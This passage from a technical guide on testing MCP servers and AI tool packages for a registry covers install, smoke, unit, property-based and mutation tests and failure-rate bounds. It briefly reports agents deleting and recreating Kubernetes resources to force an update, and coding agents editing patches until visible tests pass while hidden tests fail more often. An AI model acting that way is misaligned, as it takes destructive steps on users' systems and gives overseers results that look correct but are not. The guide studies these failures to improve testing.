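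Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how often published servers get that far. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Of these, 7,258 were active npm packages that run locally, and Afsar drew 400 of them at random. A test program started each one through `npx`, attempted the handshake, requested the list of tools and checked their input schemas. Afsar supplied no credentials, repaired nothing and gave each server one attempt.

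| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The same program completed the handshake with 16 of 24 servers (66.7%) in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Afsar treats the gap of 17.9 percentage points between this rate and the random draw's as the size of the bias from hand-picking. A bias in that direction is plausible, but 24 servers are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the hand-picked rate is about 47% to 82%, which includes the rate for the random draw.

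Missing credentials explain only a minority of the failures, since nearly three times as many servers failed the handshake as needed a key. Afsar calls the servers that failed "inert", but a single attempt can't establish that. A busy machine or a brief network fault could have stopped some of them, and slow starts were cut off by a time limit that included the time `npx` took to install the package. Afsar therefore presents 48.8% as a lower bound on the share of servers that could start.

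The 150 failures probably have several causes. Because `npx` installs and starts a server in one command, the figure doesn't separate packages that failed to install from those that crashed while loading. Some servers may have failed because they needed an argument, such as a folder path. Afsar doesn't give the npm version, but if it was npm 12, some may have failed because `npx` skipped the script that builds one of their components.

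The study also covers only local npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August, down from 35.1% in mid-July. Its sample leaves out remote servers, Python packages and container images. Other studies have reported higher start rates for differently chosen servers. *My Credentials, Please* started 72.7% of its Node servers, and the developers of the MCPZoo collection repaired servers that would not start.

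The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a seriously invalid schema. One server completed the handshake but offered no tools, so a registry that checked only the handshake would have passed it. For 58.8% of the tools, the server supplied none of the optional annotations that tell a client, for example, whether a tool only reads data, so a registry would need other information to decide which of those tools it can safely call.

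A registry that gave each submission one attempt, as Afsar did, would reject about half of these packages, an unknown number of them wrongly.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The table lists common failures and where the fault usually lies.

| Failure | What the log shows | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| pip can't find a package published minutes ago | `No matching distribution found` | Test: refresh the cache and retry |
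| Two requirements conflict | `ResolutionImpossible`, or many versions of one library and then a time-out | Package, or one of its dependencies |
| No wheel suits the machine | A compiler or backend error; with `--only-binary`, `No matching distribution found` | Environment, unless the package claims to support it |
| A build tries to download something offline | A connection error during the build | Test if it failed to supply a declared build tool; otherwise package |
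| A file doesn't match its digest | `THESE PACKAGES DO NOT MATCH THE HASHES` | Unknown until someone compares the two files |
| npm skipped an install script | A successful installation with a list of skipped scripts, then `Cannot find module` | Test: allow the script in a second run |
| The package needs another Node version | An `EBADENGINE` warning, often followed by a crash at startup | Environment |
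| The manifest omits a dependency | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'pandas'` | Package |
| A system library is missing | `cannot open shared object file` | Environment, or package if its instructions omit the library |
| The manifest misspells an entry point | `AttributeError: module ... has no attribute ...` | Package |
| The code writes to a protected folder on import | `Read-only file system` or `Permission denied` | Package if users would hit the same limit; otherwise environment |
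| The sandbox ran out of memory | `Killed`, or exit code 137 | Environment, unless the package needs far more than its task warrants |
| The server needs a key or an argument | A message naming the missing setting, then an early exit | Test |
| Importing the module starts a server | No error, then a time-out | Test: start it as a program |

npm needs its engine warning read with care, because by default it installs a package even if the package declares itself incompatible with the current Node version. The crash comes later, and a log that keeps only the last error hides the cause.

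Other evidence may be missing from the log. npm runs install scripts in the background and doesn't show their output unless the tester sets `--foreground-scripts`. Python's `build` tool forwards the backend's error messages but, according to PyPA's *How it Works*, can't collect log files that the backend writes in its own working folder. The registry should copy those files before it deletes the sandbox.

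When the cause of a failure is unclear, the tester can change one thing and run the test again. If a package fails in the minimal image and passes after the tester adds a compiler, the image caused the failure. Packages that need a key the registry doesn't have should get a separate result, such as "not tested". The 53 servers in Afsar's study that needed credentials would get this result, since the study gives no reason to think they were broken.

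### Both tests on `csv-summary`

Assume that the developer of `csv-summary` has published a wheel. The registry chooses pandas 2.2.3 and runs these commands in the sandbox:

```text
pip download --only-binary=:all: --dest /packages csv-summary==1.0.0 pandas==2.2.3
# disconnect the network; write exact versions and digests to locked.txt
python -m venv /install
/install/bin/pip install --no-index --find-links /packages --require-hashes -r locked.txt
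/install/bin/python -I import_test.py
```

The first command downloads seven wheels: `csv-summary`, pandas, and five libraries that pandas needs directly or indirectly. The second creates an empty Python environment, and the third installs the seven wheels in it without a network connection. In the last command, `-I` stops Python from searching the script's own folder or any folders named in environment variables. Suppose that pip reports a successful installation and the script prints its final line. The registry can then record two results:

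- **Installation:** On 3 November 2026, pip 26.2 installed `csv-summary` 1.0.0 and six other wheels, with the digests in `locked.txt`, in an empty Python 3.12 environment on Linux. It had no network connection and built nothing from source.
- **Import:** Python 3.12 then loaded `csv_summary.tools` from that installation within 60 seconds, as an unprivileged user and without a network connection. The module contained callable objects named `describe` and `column_mean`.

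Both results apply only to pandas 2.2.3, and a user's installer may install a newer version. A Mac user gets different files even for the same versions, because pandas and numpy contain compiled code and need a separate wheel for each kind of machine.

If the sandbox logs no connection attempts while the module loads, the registry can report that too. The log doesn't cover what the tools do when an agent calls them, because the import never ran the code inside the two functions. The author could replace the body of `column_mean` with a single line that raises an error, and `csv-summary` would still pass both tests.

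## Smoke tests

A smoke test is the first of the four tests to run the code inside `describe` and `column_mean`. The registry now needs arguments for each call and a way to judge each reply, both of which are hard to get for a package that nobody at the registry has seen.

### Testing an MCP server

An MCP server takes the most steps, because the tester has to communicate with it through the protocol. Assume that the developer of `csv-summary` also offers the two tools as a local server that starts with the command `csv-summary-server`. A test client would then do the following:

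1. Start the server as a separate program and connect to its standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) allows only protocol messages on standard output, so one leftover `print` statement can break a server that otherwise works. Log messages go to the error stream, and text there doesn't necessarily mean that anything failed.
2. Complete the handshake, or agree on a protocol version in some other way.
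3. Request the list of tools, including any further pages, and compare the names with the manifest.
4. Check that every input schema is valid.
5. Call one tool that only reads data, such as `describe`.
6. Check the reply.
7. Close the server's input and wait for it to exit. If it keeps running, the client stops it by force and logs that, because the same server could leave stray processes on users' machines.

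The second step depends on the server's age. The protocol dropped its handshake in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries a version number, and a client can send `server/discover` to ask which versions a server supports. Older servers don't recognise that request, so the test client should try it first and fall back to the old handshake if it gets an unfamiliar error or no reply. The old handshake is still common. In Afsar's August sample, 192 of the 195 servers that started up used a protocol version from June 2025, although some may also support newer versions that the test client didn't offer.

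The list of tools can be incomplete without any sign that some are missing. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so a tester without an account may see only some of the package's tools.

A protocol error in the reply usually means the request was wrong, for example because no tool has that name. If the tool itself fails, the server returns a result marked `isError: true`. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes this as a successful result at the protocol level, so a tester who checks only for a valid protocol response will record a failed call as a pass. A server can also reply that it needs more input to finish. The test client shouldn't agree to such requests automatically. In an example from the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the server asks for confirmation before deleting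 three files.

The protocol's developers provide a test client called the Inspector, which can run from the command line:

```text
mcp-inspector --cli csv-summary-server --method tools/list --strict
mcp-inspector --cli csv-summary-server --method tools/call \
  --tool-name describe --tool-arg path=/data/sample.csv
```

Each command connects to the server, makes one request and exits. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, exit code 5 means that a tool returned an error, and exit code 6 means a serious schema problem. The registry can run the Inspector outside the sandbox, as long as the launch command starts the server inside it.

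### Python tools and skills

The tester can call a plain Python tool directly, without a protocol. For each tool, the tester starts a new Python process, imports the function, calls it and converts the result to JSON, since the agent's software will have to pass the result to a model as text. The tool names come from the manifest and the parameters from the function's definition. Because each tool has its own process, a crash in one doesn't prevent the tester from calling the others.

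The tester can smoke-test a skill by running its scripts. `SKILL.md` often shows an example command, which the tester can run on a sample file in a copy of the skill's folder. The tester then checks the exit code and any file the script should have produced. If the instructions contain no example, running the script with `--help` shows that it starts and can read its command line, but little else. Some scripts ignore `--help` and begin their real work, so even this test should run in the sandbox.

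### Where the arguments come from

The package's author can supply example calls in the manifest. These are the most likely to work, because the author knows what each parameter expects. For the same reason, they seldom expose faults the author hadn't noticed. An author can also pick the one call that succeeds. The manifest of `csv-summary` has no examples. MCP tool definitions have no separate field for example calls, but since July their schemas may use any keyword from the current JSON Schema standard, including `examples`.

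A program can also generate arguments from the input schema. *MCPGuard* (2026) describes this as an established way to test web services, in which testers also check the replies against the schema. Tan and colleagues generate arguments with simple rules in SandScope. Text fields get a marked string, and fields that look like file paths get the path of a prepared file. Number fields get small constants, yes/no fields always get true, and fields with a fixed list of options get the first option.

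Generated values have the right type but often make no sense. For `column_mean`, these rules would supply a real file and the name of a column that isn't in it. pandas would raise a `KeyError`, and the registry might record a fault in the tool even though the request was impossible. Generated identifiers can also be invalid. In the MCP specification's shopping basket example, `add_item` works only with a `basket_id` returned by an earlier call to `create_basket`. The rules also set every yes/no field to true, which leaves much of the code untested and could replace existing data if the field is called `overwrite`.

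The tester may have to read the error message to tell bad arguments from a broken tool. Under a clarification to the Model Context Protocol specification, servers report rejected arguments with `isError: true`, the same flag they use for a failed web request. The test client can also cause a rejection by changing a valid argument. The Inspector, for example, converts `--tool-arg zip=10001` to a number, so a tool that expects a postcode as text may reject it.

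A language model can propose better arguments after reading the description and schema. It will enter a real city for a weather tool, and it can call `describe` first to find a column for `column_mean`. But the description and schema don't show which records exist in an account, so the model may invent plausible identifiers. It will probably also choose common values like London over awkward ones, such as a place name with an accent. Its proposals vary between runs, though the registry can save the arguments that worked and reuse them in later tests.

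### What counts as a good reply

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct. Smoke tests often use a weak oracle that checks only that the call produces no error and returns valid JSON. A weather tool passes this check if it returns an empty reply, last week's forecast from a cache, or a hard-coded temperature. It also passes if it returns the text "Error: missing API key" without setting `isError`.

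An output schema helps a little, because an MCP tool that declares one must return structured results that conform to it, and the client can check that they do. The specification's sample weather tool, for example, must return a temperature, a description of the conditions and the humidity. Conformance doesn't show that these values are correct, since a tool that returned 22.5 degrees, partly cloudy and 65% for every city on every day would also conform.

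An empty list is the right answer when a search finds nothing, which is usual when the search term is a generated string. A smoke test that fails every empty reply would therefore fail some tools that work.

Where the registry controls the data, it can put a random column name in the sample file just before the test, so that `describe` has to read the file to return that name. For a live weather service, the tester can request data for two distant cities and compare the replies, or look for today's date. These checks catch canned and stale answers, but someone still has to write unit tests to check whether the values are correct.

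### SandScope's test of 100 repositories

Tan and colleagues tried automated calls on 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub. They could attempt to run 91 of them, and for each they tried to build the server, start it, list its tools and call some of them. SandScope completed all four steps for 35. Of the remaining 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or complete the handshake, and 6 failed or timed out during a call.

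The overall success rate of 38.5% is a poor measure of how many servers are broken, because the collection included example code and MCP-related libraries, not just servers. Of the 42 dedicated servers, 28 completed the scan, and none of the failures came at the call stage. However, a server can complete the scan even if its tools fail, because SandScope logs a failed call and continues with the next tool.

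Tan and colleagues then made further calls to the 35 repositories that had completed the first scan, this time choosing tools that seemed likely to reveal files or settings. Of the 33 that ran again, 12 returned at least one of SandScope's decoy values, with 60 such findings in total.

Tan and colleagues say the findings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and the cases they describe differ a lot in seriousness. In one, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a planted environment variable, so it would presumably have shown a real key to the model. In another, a tool for working with code repositories repeated a made-up name in its error message, which is ordinary behaviour.

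Even these further calls left much of the tools' behaviour unexplored. In 19 of the 33 repositories, the tool descriptions suggested that at least one tool could contact an outside service, but only 5 of the 19 showed signs of network use. The tools in the other 14 may have needed a key or more realistic arguments. Another 4 repositories showed signs of network use that their tool descriptions didn't suggest, although SandScope's classifier may have mislabelled some of those descriptions.

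### Tools that are unsafe or impossible to call

Before calling tools, the registry has to recognise which ones need credentials, charge for each call, or do something it can't undo, such as sending an email. In its second round of calls, SandScope leaves out tools whose names or descriptions suggest risky actions, such as "delete", "create", "run" or "deploy". This excludes a harmless `create_chart` and may let through `notify_customers`. Annotations that mark a tool as read-only are little help, since most tools in Afsar's sample had none and clients aren't supposed to trust annotations from an untrusted server.

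The registry then has three options for each such tool.

| Option | What a successful result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the tool | Nothing, because no call took place | Whether the tool works at all |
| Mock the outside service | The code handles the mock's replies | Whether the real service behaves like the mock |
| Use a test account | The tool worked with the real service | Whether it works with a user's own data and permissions |

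Mocking is the safest way to run the code, but the mock should replace the service behind the tool, not the tool itself. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* includes a system that replaces the tool with a language model, which reads the tool's documentation, checks the arguments and writes a realistic reply. It does this partly because calls to the real servers cost money beyond a free allowance. This suits the study's purpose of testing agents, but none of the package's own code runs.

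A test account gives the best evidence. It's a real account that contains only invented data, and it should have a spending limit and the narrowest permissions the tool can work with. An email tool should be able to send email only to addresses the registry owns. However, the test gives a working key and a network connection to code nobody has read, so the registry should revoke the key as soon as the test ends. Some services don't offer a suitable account. Payment companies often provide a test mode, but a restaurant booking service may not.

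Skipping a test is often the only practical choice, but it must then be recorded as "not tested", never as "passed". The two are easy to confuse because a test that never ran produces no error, and many pipelines treat exit code 0 as a pass. For example, the Inspector can check a skill's files against their digests. If the skill lists no digests, the Inspector reports it as unverifiable but still exits with 0, unless the tester adds `--require-digests`. Missing logins are easier to handle because, with `--stored-auth-only`, the Inspector stops immediately and gives the reason as `auth_required`, which a pipeline can record as "not tested".

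If skipped tools counted as passes, a server with one harmless tool and nine that need a key could get the same result as a server whose ten tools all replied. Developers could also avoid most of the test by requiring a key. The registry should therefore publish a result for each tool and a total, such as "1 of 10 tools called, 9 not tested".

### Calls made by a model

A script specifies which tool to call and what arguments to use, but an agent has to work both out from the tool descriptions and a user's request. Murray and Chun, in *My MCP Server Code Works, but the Agent Fails*, list problems that this can cause even with a well-tested server. The agent may not understand when to use a tool, may fill in the arguments wrongly, or may misread the output.

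*The Open Source Economic Index* used a model to test servers tool by tool. The model received the server's name and the name, description and input schema of each tool. It was instructed to call every tool with realistic arguments, to retry up to twice if its arguments caused an error, and to move on if the server itself failed. It then marked each tool as a pass or a fail. A pass required "real, non-error data consistent with its described purpose", and empty or meaningless output counted as a fail. Of 8,233 tools, 2,763 (33.6%) passed.

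Having a model call the tools and judge their output is a stronger test than checking for valid JSON and no errors, because the model can notice that a weather tool has returned a list of films. It could still accept a realistic but invented forecast. Failures are also harder to interpret, since the cause may be a fault in the tool's code, an unavailable service or poor arguments from the model. With 12 servers, the test exceeded the model's context window, a problem that a script would miss. The original instructions tell the model to call every tool, so a registry that adopts them should add an exception for tools that send, buy or delete things.

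Those instructions also mean that the model never has to decide whether a tool is worth using. MCP Checker, an open-source program that Murray created, tests that decision. The tester writes a file containing a user's request, any setup steps, checks on the result and the tools that the agent should call. An agent then receives the request, and a proxy between the agent and the server records every call.

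The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your MCP Server Works. Your Agent Doesn't. Here's Why* describes a demonstration of four simple text tools with vague descriptions and names, such as `process` and `transform`. The agent completed seven of nine tasks, but MCP Checker still reported failures because the agent had changed the text itself without calling the tools. After the presenters improved the names and descriptions, all nine tasks passed. Both versions of the tools would probably have passed a scripted test, since a script doesn't need a good description to call a function.

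The record of calls can also show that an agent reached a correct result in a dangerous way. Murray and Chun tested a server for managing Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. When Kubernetes rejected an update, agents tended to delete the resource and recreate it with the new settings. The final state was right, but on a live system this could cause an outage or data loss.

Model-driven tests can give different verdicts on the same package because the model may choose another tool or other arguments, or stop sooner. Murray and Chun found that agents seemed to give up faster as tool descriptions, inputs and outputs became longer. Some MCP Checker tasks use a second model to judge the agent's answer, and that judgement can also vary. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, the strict and lenient modes differ only in the instructions given to this judge. Afsar cites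 an audit of tool-calling benchmarks by Bhat and colleagues, who found that scores from repeated runs of one setup differed by as much as 18.9 percentage points.

A single smoke-test run is weak evidence, especially for packages with many tools. If a model uses each of ten tools correctly 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it gets all ten right in about 35% of runs (0.9 to the power of 10). A registry that required one perfect run would reject that package about two times in three. The registry would do better to repeat each task and publish the count, for example "9 of 10 runs", with the model's name and version.

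Running a scripted call first makes the results easier to interpret. If the script succeeds and the model fails, the description or the model is probably at fault. If both fail, the tester should look at the code and the environment first.

### A smoke test of `csv-summary`

The registry writes a three-row file to `/data/sample.csv`, with a random ending on one column name:

```text
region,amount_7f2a,date
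North,2,2026-01-05
South,4,2026-01-06
East,6,2026-01-07
```

The package has only two tools, and both just read files, so one script can call them both:

```python
import json
import sys
from csv_summary.tools import column_mean, describe

path, column = sys.argv[1:]
print(json.dumps(describe(path), allow_nan=False))
print(json.dumps(column_mean(path, column), allow_nan=False))
print("smoke test finished")
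```

The setting `allow_nan=False` makes the script stop with an error if it tries to write the average of an empty column. Pandas returns that average as "not a number", which Python writes by default as `NaN`, and `NaN` isn't valid JSON.

The registry runs the script in the same sandbox and with the same installation as the import test:

```text
/install/bin/python -I smoke_test.py /data/sample.csv amount_7f2a
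```

The output is:

```text
["region", "amount_7f2a", "date"]
4.0
smoke test finished
```

The program that controls the sandbox checks that the exit code is 0, that the first line is a list containing `amount_7f2a`, that the second line is a number, and that the final message is there. If the log also shows no connection attempts and no access to the decoy file, the registry can record:

- **Smoke test:** On 3 November 2026, a script called 2 of 2 tools in `csv-summary` 1.0.0 on a three-row file. `describe` returned a list that included a column name generated for this test, and `column_mean` returned a number. The log showed no connection attempts and no access to the decoy file.
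- **Model-driven calls:** Not tested.

The average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, but the smoke test didn't check that. If the author had typed `sum()` instead of `mean()`, the second line would have been `12.0` and the package would still have passed.

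## Unit tests and tools that give wrong answers

A unit test would have caught the `sum()` mistake, because it compares the tool's answer with one that someone worked out beforehand. This one uses pytest, a common Python testing tool:

```python
from csv_summary.tools import column_mean

def test_column_mean(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "sales.csv"
    path.write_text("region,amount\nNorth,2\nSouth,4\nEast,6\n")
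    assert column_mean(path, "amount") == 4
```

The test fixes an input (the file and the column name), an expected output (4) and an oracle, here the `==` comparison. Rounding can make the computed average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 come out as 0.20000000000000004, which `== 0.2` would reject, so tests on decimals usually allow a small tolerance.

The source of the expected output matters more. Whoever wrote this test calculated it by adding 2, 4 and 6 and dividing by three. If they had instead run `column_mean` and copied its result, the test could detect later changes to the function but not an existing mistake.

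### A wrong average that passes

Suppose a user complains that `column_mean` returns "not a number" for an empty column. The developer fixes this in version 1.1.0 by replacing blank cells with zero:

```python
def column_mean(path, column):
    return float(pd.read_csv(path)[column].fillna(0).mean())
```

An empty column now gives 0.0, which is valid JSON. But a column containing 10, 20, a blank and 30 gives 15, because the function divides 60 by four instead of three. Version 1.0.0 gave 20, since pandas ignores blanks by default, as spreadsheet programs do. An agent would pass the 15 on to the user with no sign that anything was wrong.

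The unit test above still passes because its file has no blanks. A coverage tool, which records which lines run during a test, would report 100% for this function because the test runs the single line in its body.

The tool's description is only "Return the average of one column of a CSV file". A shop that leaves the cell blank on days without sales might even want 15. The developer should state the rule for blanks in the description, so that the model can choose the tool correctly and a tester can check the results against the rule. From here on, the rule is that blanks don't count.

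### Who writes the tests

Even the developer, who knows best what `column_mean` should do, may wrongly believe that blanks count as zero. The developer will then write 15 as the expected answer, and a corrected version of the tool will fail the test.

A registry also has to be careful how it runs a publisher's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of using tests to judge changes to code. In one, researchers re-ran the output of early automatic repair programs and found a setup in which the repaired PHP interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed. A registry has a similar weakness if it runs the publisher's tests in the same process as the package and reads only the exit code. It should record the name and result of every test, because pytest also exits with 0 when it skips every test.

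Tests written by the registry's staff don't repeat the developer's misunderstandings, but the staff have to work out what each tool is for. This is feasible for common jobs. For example, they could test every package that reads tables with one set of CSV files containing blanks, quoted commas and accented names. For tools that rely on an outside service, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* recommends checking how the server handles malformed, empty, oversized, partial or unexpected results. A mocked service can supply all of these.

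Outside testers can also turn their own assumptions into requirements. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks from Python projects. For 53 of the tasks, the new tests depended on details of one solution and could have rejected other correct ones. A registry test that required `column_mean` to raise a `KeyError` for an unknown column would have the same flaw, since a different error with a clear message would serve users just as well.

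A language model can write tests for thousands of packages, but the tests depend heavily on what is already in the conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve short programming exercises and kept only solutions with faults that were fairly hard to find. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one containing only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone.

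Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since both sets of tests ran about 95 to 99% of the lines on average. The tests written from the description often triggered fewer of the faults, yet they detected more. Models given the code apparently tended to use its wrong answers as the expected ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't help.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a Java library function for comparing two pieces of text that wrongly returned "false" when both contained "abc" but were stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "false", while the same model given the corrected code wrote a test requiring "true". A model that reads `fillna(0)` could easily make the same mistake and write a test that requires 15.

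The registry should therefore give the model the tool's description and schema in a new conversation, but not its code. Descriptions are often vague, but this may matter less than expected. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the task descriptions vaguer, the resulting tests still detected more faults on average than tests from a model given the original description and the code.

Someone should still check the tests' expected outputs. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, about 80% or more of those incorrect tests had a valid input but a wrong expected output.

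*SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) sets a harder challenge by requiring the model's tests for each task to accept a whole pool of correct solutions and reject a pool of incorrect ones. With the best setup, the tests distinguished the original buggy code from the official fix in 59.3% of tasks, but judged every sampled solution correctly in only 9.2%.

### Other ways to find the defect

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Nobody has to supply the exact answers. An average, for example, must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the column. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule looks like this:

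```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

cells = st.one_of(st.none(), st.integers(-1000, 1000))

@given(st.lists(cells, min_size=1))
def test_average_is_in_range(values):
    numbers = [v for v in values if v is not None]
    assume(numbers)                      # skip empty columns
    result = column_mean(write_csv(values), "amount")
    assert min(numbers) <= result <= max(numbers)
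```

The helper `write_csv` (not shown) writes the values into a file with two columns. Version 1.1.0 satisfies the rule for 10, 20, a blank and 30, since 15 lies between 10 and 30. But Hypothesis would soon generate an input such as 1 and a blank. The function returns 0.5 for that input, so the test would fail.

The test finds the defect only because `cells` includes blanks. If `cells` generated only numbers, every run would pass. Every run could also pass if `write_csv` produced a single-column file, because a blank cell would then be an empty line, which pandas skips by default.

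Models can write these tests too. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the higher-scoring reports and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42 to 70%). One confirmed bug was in NumPy, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that should contain only positive ones.

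The agent can't reliably tell a bug from a deliberate design choice. It reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar.

Later results are similar. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, filed 180 bug reports on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Of these, 44 duplicated existing reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, using only bugs that the libraries' own tests missed, and the best agent found 83% of them. Having LLMs write property-based tests is probably the most promising way for a registry to find wrong answers in packages that nobody there understands well,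 provided that someone reviews the reports before rejecting a package.

Another approach, differential testing, is to run a second implementation on the same input and compare the results. A few lines that read the file with Python's `csv` module and average only the nonblank cells would return 20, and the mismatch with the tool's result of 15 would expose the defect. As with the property-based test, the input has to contain a blank cell for the defect to show.

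The second implementation can make the same mistake. If the tester imports the file using the command-line tool for SQLite, a small database program, the blank cell becomes an empty string. SQLite's `avg` function counts non-numeric text as zero, so it would also return 15.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A program makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they did not detect the change. In version 1.1.0, one mutant would replace `fillna(0)` with `fillna(1)`. The unit test on 2, 4 and 6 would still pass, showing that no test includes a blank, a gap that coverage did not reveal.

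The tester then has to decide what the missing test should expect. If they run the function and copy its answer, they'll write 15, the mutant will fail, and the mutation score will improve while the defect remains. Mutation testing also needs tests that pass on the original code, so if a suite already exposes the defect, the developer has to fix it before mutation testing can begin.

Evidence from larger programs supports this preference for mutants over coverage. Yu and colleagues counted the tasks in which new tests rejected at least one previously accepted solution. Adding tests aimed at lines that hadn't run raised the count from 190 to 198, while tests aimed at deliberately wrong solutions raised it to 251.

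Zhao and colleagues compared the coverage of model-written tests with how well they detected real bugs in 318 Java methods. When models wrote tests from corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to catch more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). The correlation was weak when the models worked from the buggy code. A registry's operators don't know whether submitted code is correct, so they shouldn't treat high coverage as evidence that its answers are right.

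### How often code that passes is still wrong

Several recent studies looked more closely at code that had passed its tests. Most use SWE-bench Verified, where an AI coding agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for a reported issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes selected tests from the project.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. Their strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original test used only a text password. They failed when the new test used a number.

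The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being right, which include corrected tests for the 53 tasks where the first attempt was too strict. Leaving out those tasks lowers the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of all patches. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others, much as `column_mean` does.

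*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used differential testing on 877 passing patches from three coding tools. Running all of the projects' tests, instead of only the selected ones, showed that 68 patches were wrong. In generated tests, 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, but this counts the undecided cases as not wrong, so the true share could be higher.

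People often disagree about such cases. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues review, professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each patch. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches.

Wu and colleagues also report results for patches selected using tests that models wrote. Among the patches that passed these tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 (21.8%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the test results, more patches passed the visible tests, but the shares that failed the hidden ones rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. A developer whose agent keeps editing a package until its tests pass could run into the same problem, so the registry should keep some of its tests private.

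These studies cover patches to established projects by models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages don't carry over to tool packages. They still give reason to doubt that wrong answers are rare among packages that pass. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) catalogue 833 confirmed faults from 473 actively maintained projects. They point out that a server can compile, start and keep running while it gives incorrect results. Their catalogue can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it contains only faults that someone noticed and reported.

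### From passing tests to a failure rate

A registry may want to know how often a tool could still fail after passing every test. Suppose that each use fails independently with probability p. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

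| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a tool passes all n tests and n is more than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. Twenty passes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a tool that fails one time in eight would still pass all 20 tests about 7% of the time.

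The bound applies only if the tester draws the inputs at random from real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each kind of input must be as likely to appear in the tests as in actual operation. Hand-picked inputs don't meet this condition. Suppose that 30% of the columns people average contain a blank, so version 1.1.0 gives a wrong answer in about 30% of uses. If a tester types 20 files without blanks, all 20 will pass, and the formula will give an upper bound of 13.9%, less than half the true rate. Twenty files drawn at random from real use would all pass only about once in 1,250 attempts.

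Choosing difficult inputs causes the opposite error. If half of the test files contain blanks, the tool will fail more often in testing than in use. Such tests are still the best way to find faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail, and cites a classic study of IBM software as a reason. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years of use on average. Removing many such faults would hardly change how often the software fails.

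The failure rate also depends on the user's data. Someone who averages survey answers, which often have gaps, will get wrong results from version 1.1.0 far more often than someone whose data comes from a sensor that never misses a reading. A registry that publishes a bound on the failure rate should say what kind of files it sampled.

Three further conditions are easy to overlook:

- The inputs must be independent. Three hundred files that differ only in their numbers are close to one test repeated 300 times.
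- The oracle must be right. If a test checks only for a valid reply, 300 passes limit the rate of invalid replies, and the averages could all be wrong.
- The package must behave the same in tests as in use, which a malicious package may not do.

For `csv-summary`, a registry could draw 300 tables at random from public data collections, compare every average with a second implementation, and have someone inspect each disagreement. If it found no failures, it could report an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for tables like those. For a tool that books restaurants, the registry would probably have no such sample and should report only which cases it tried.

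### Flaky tests

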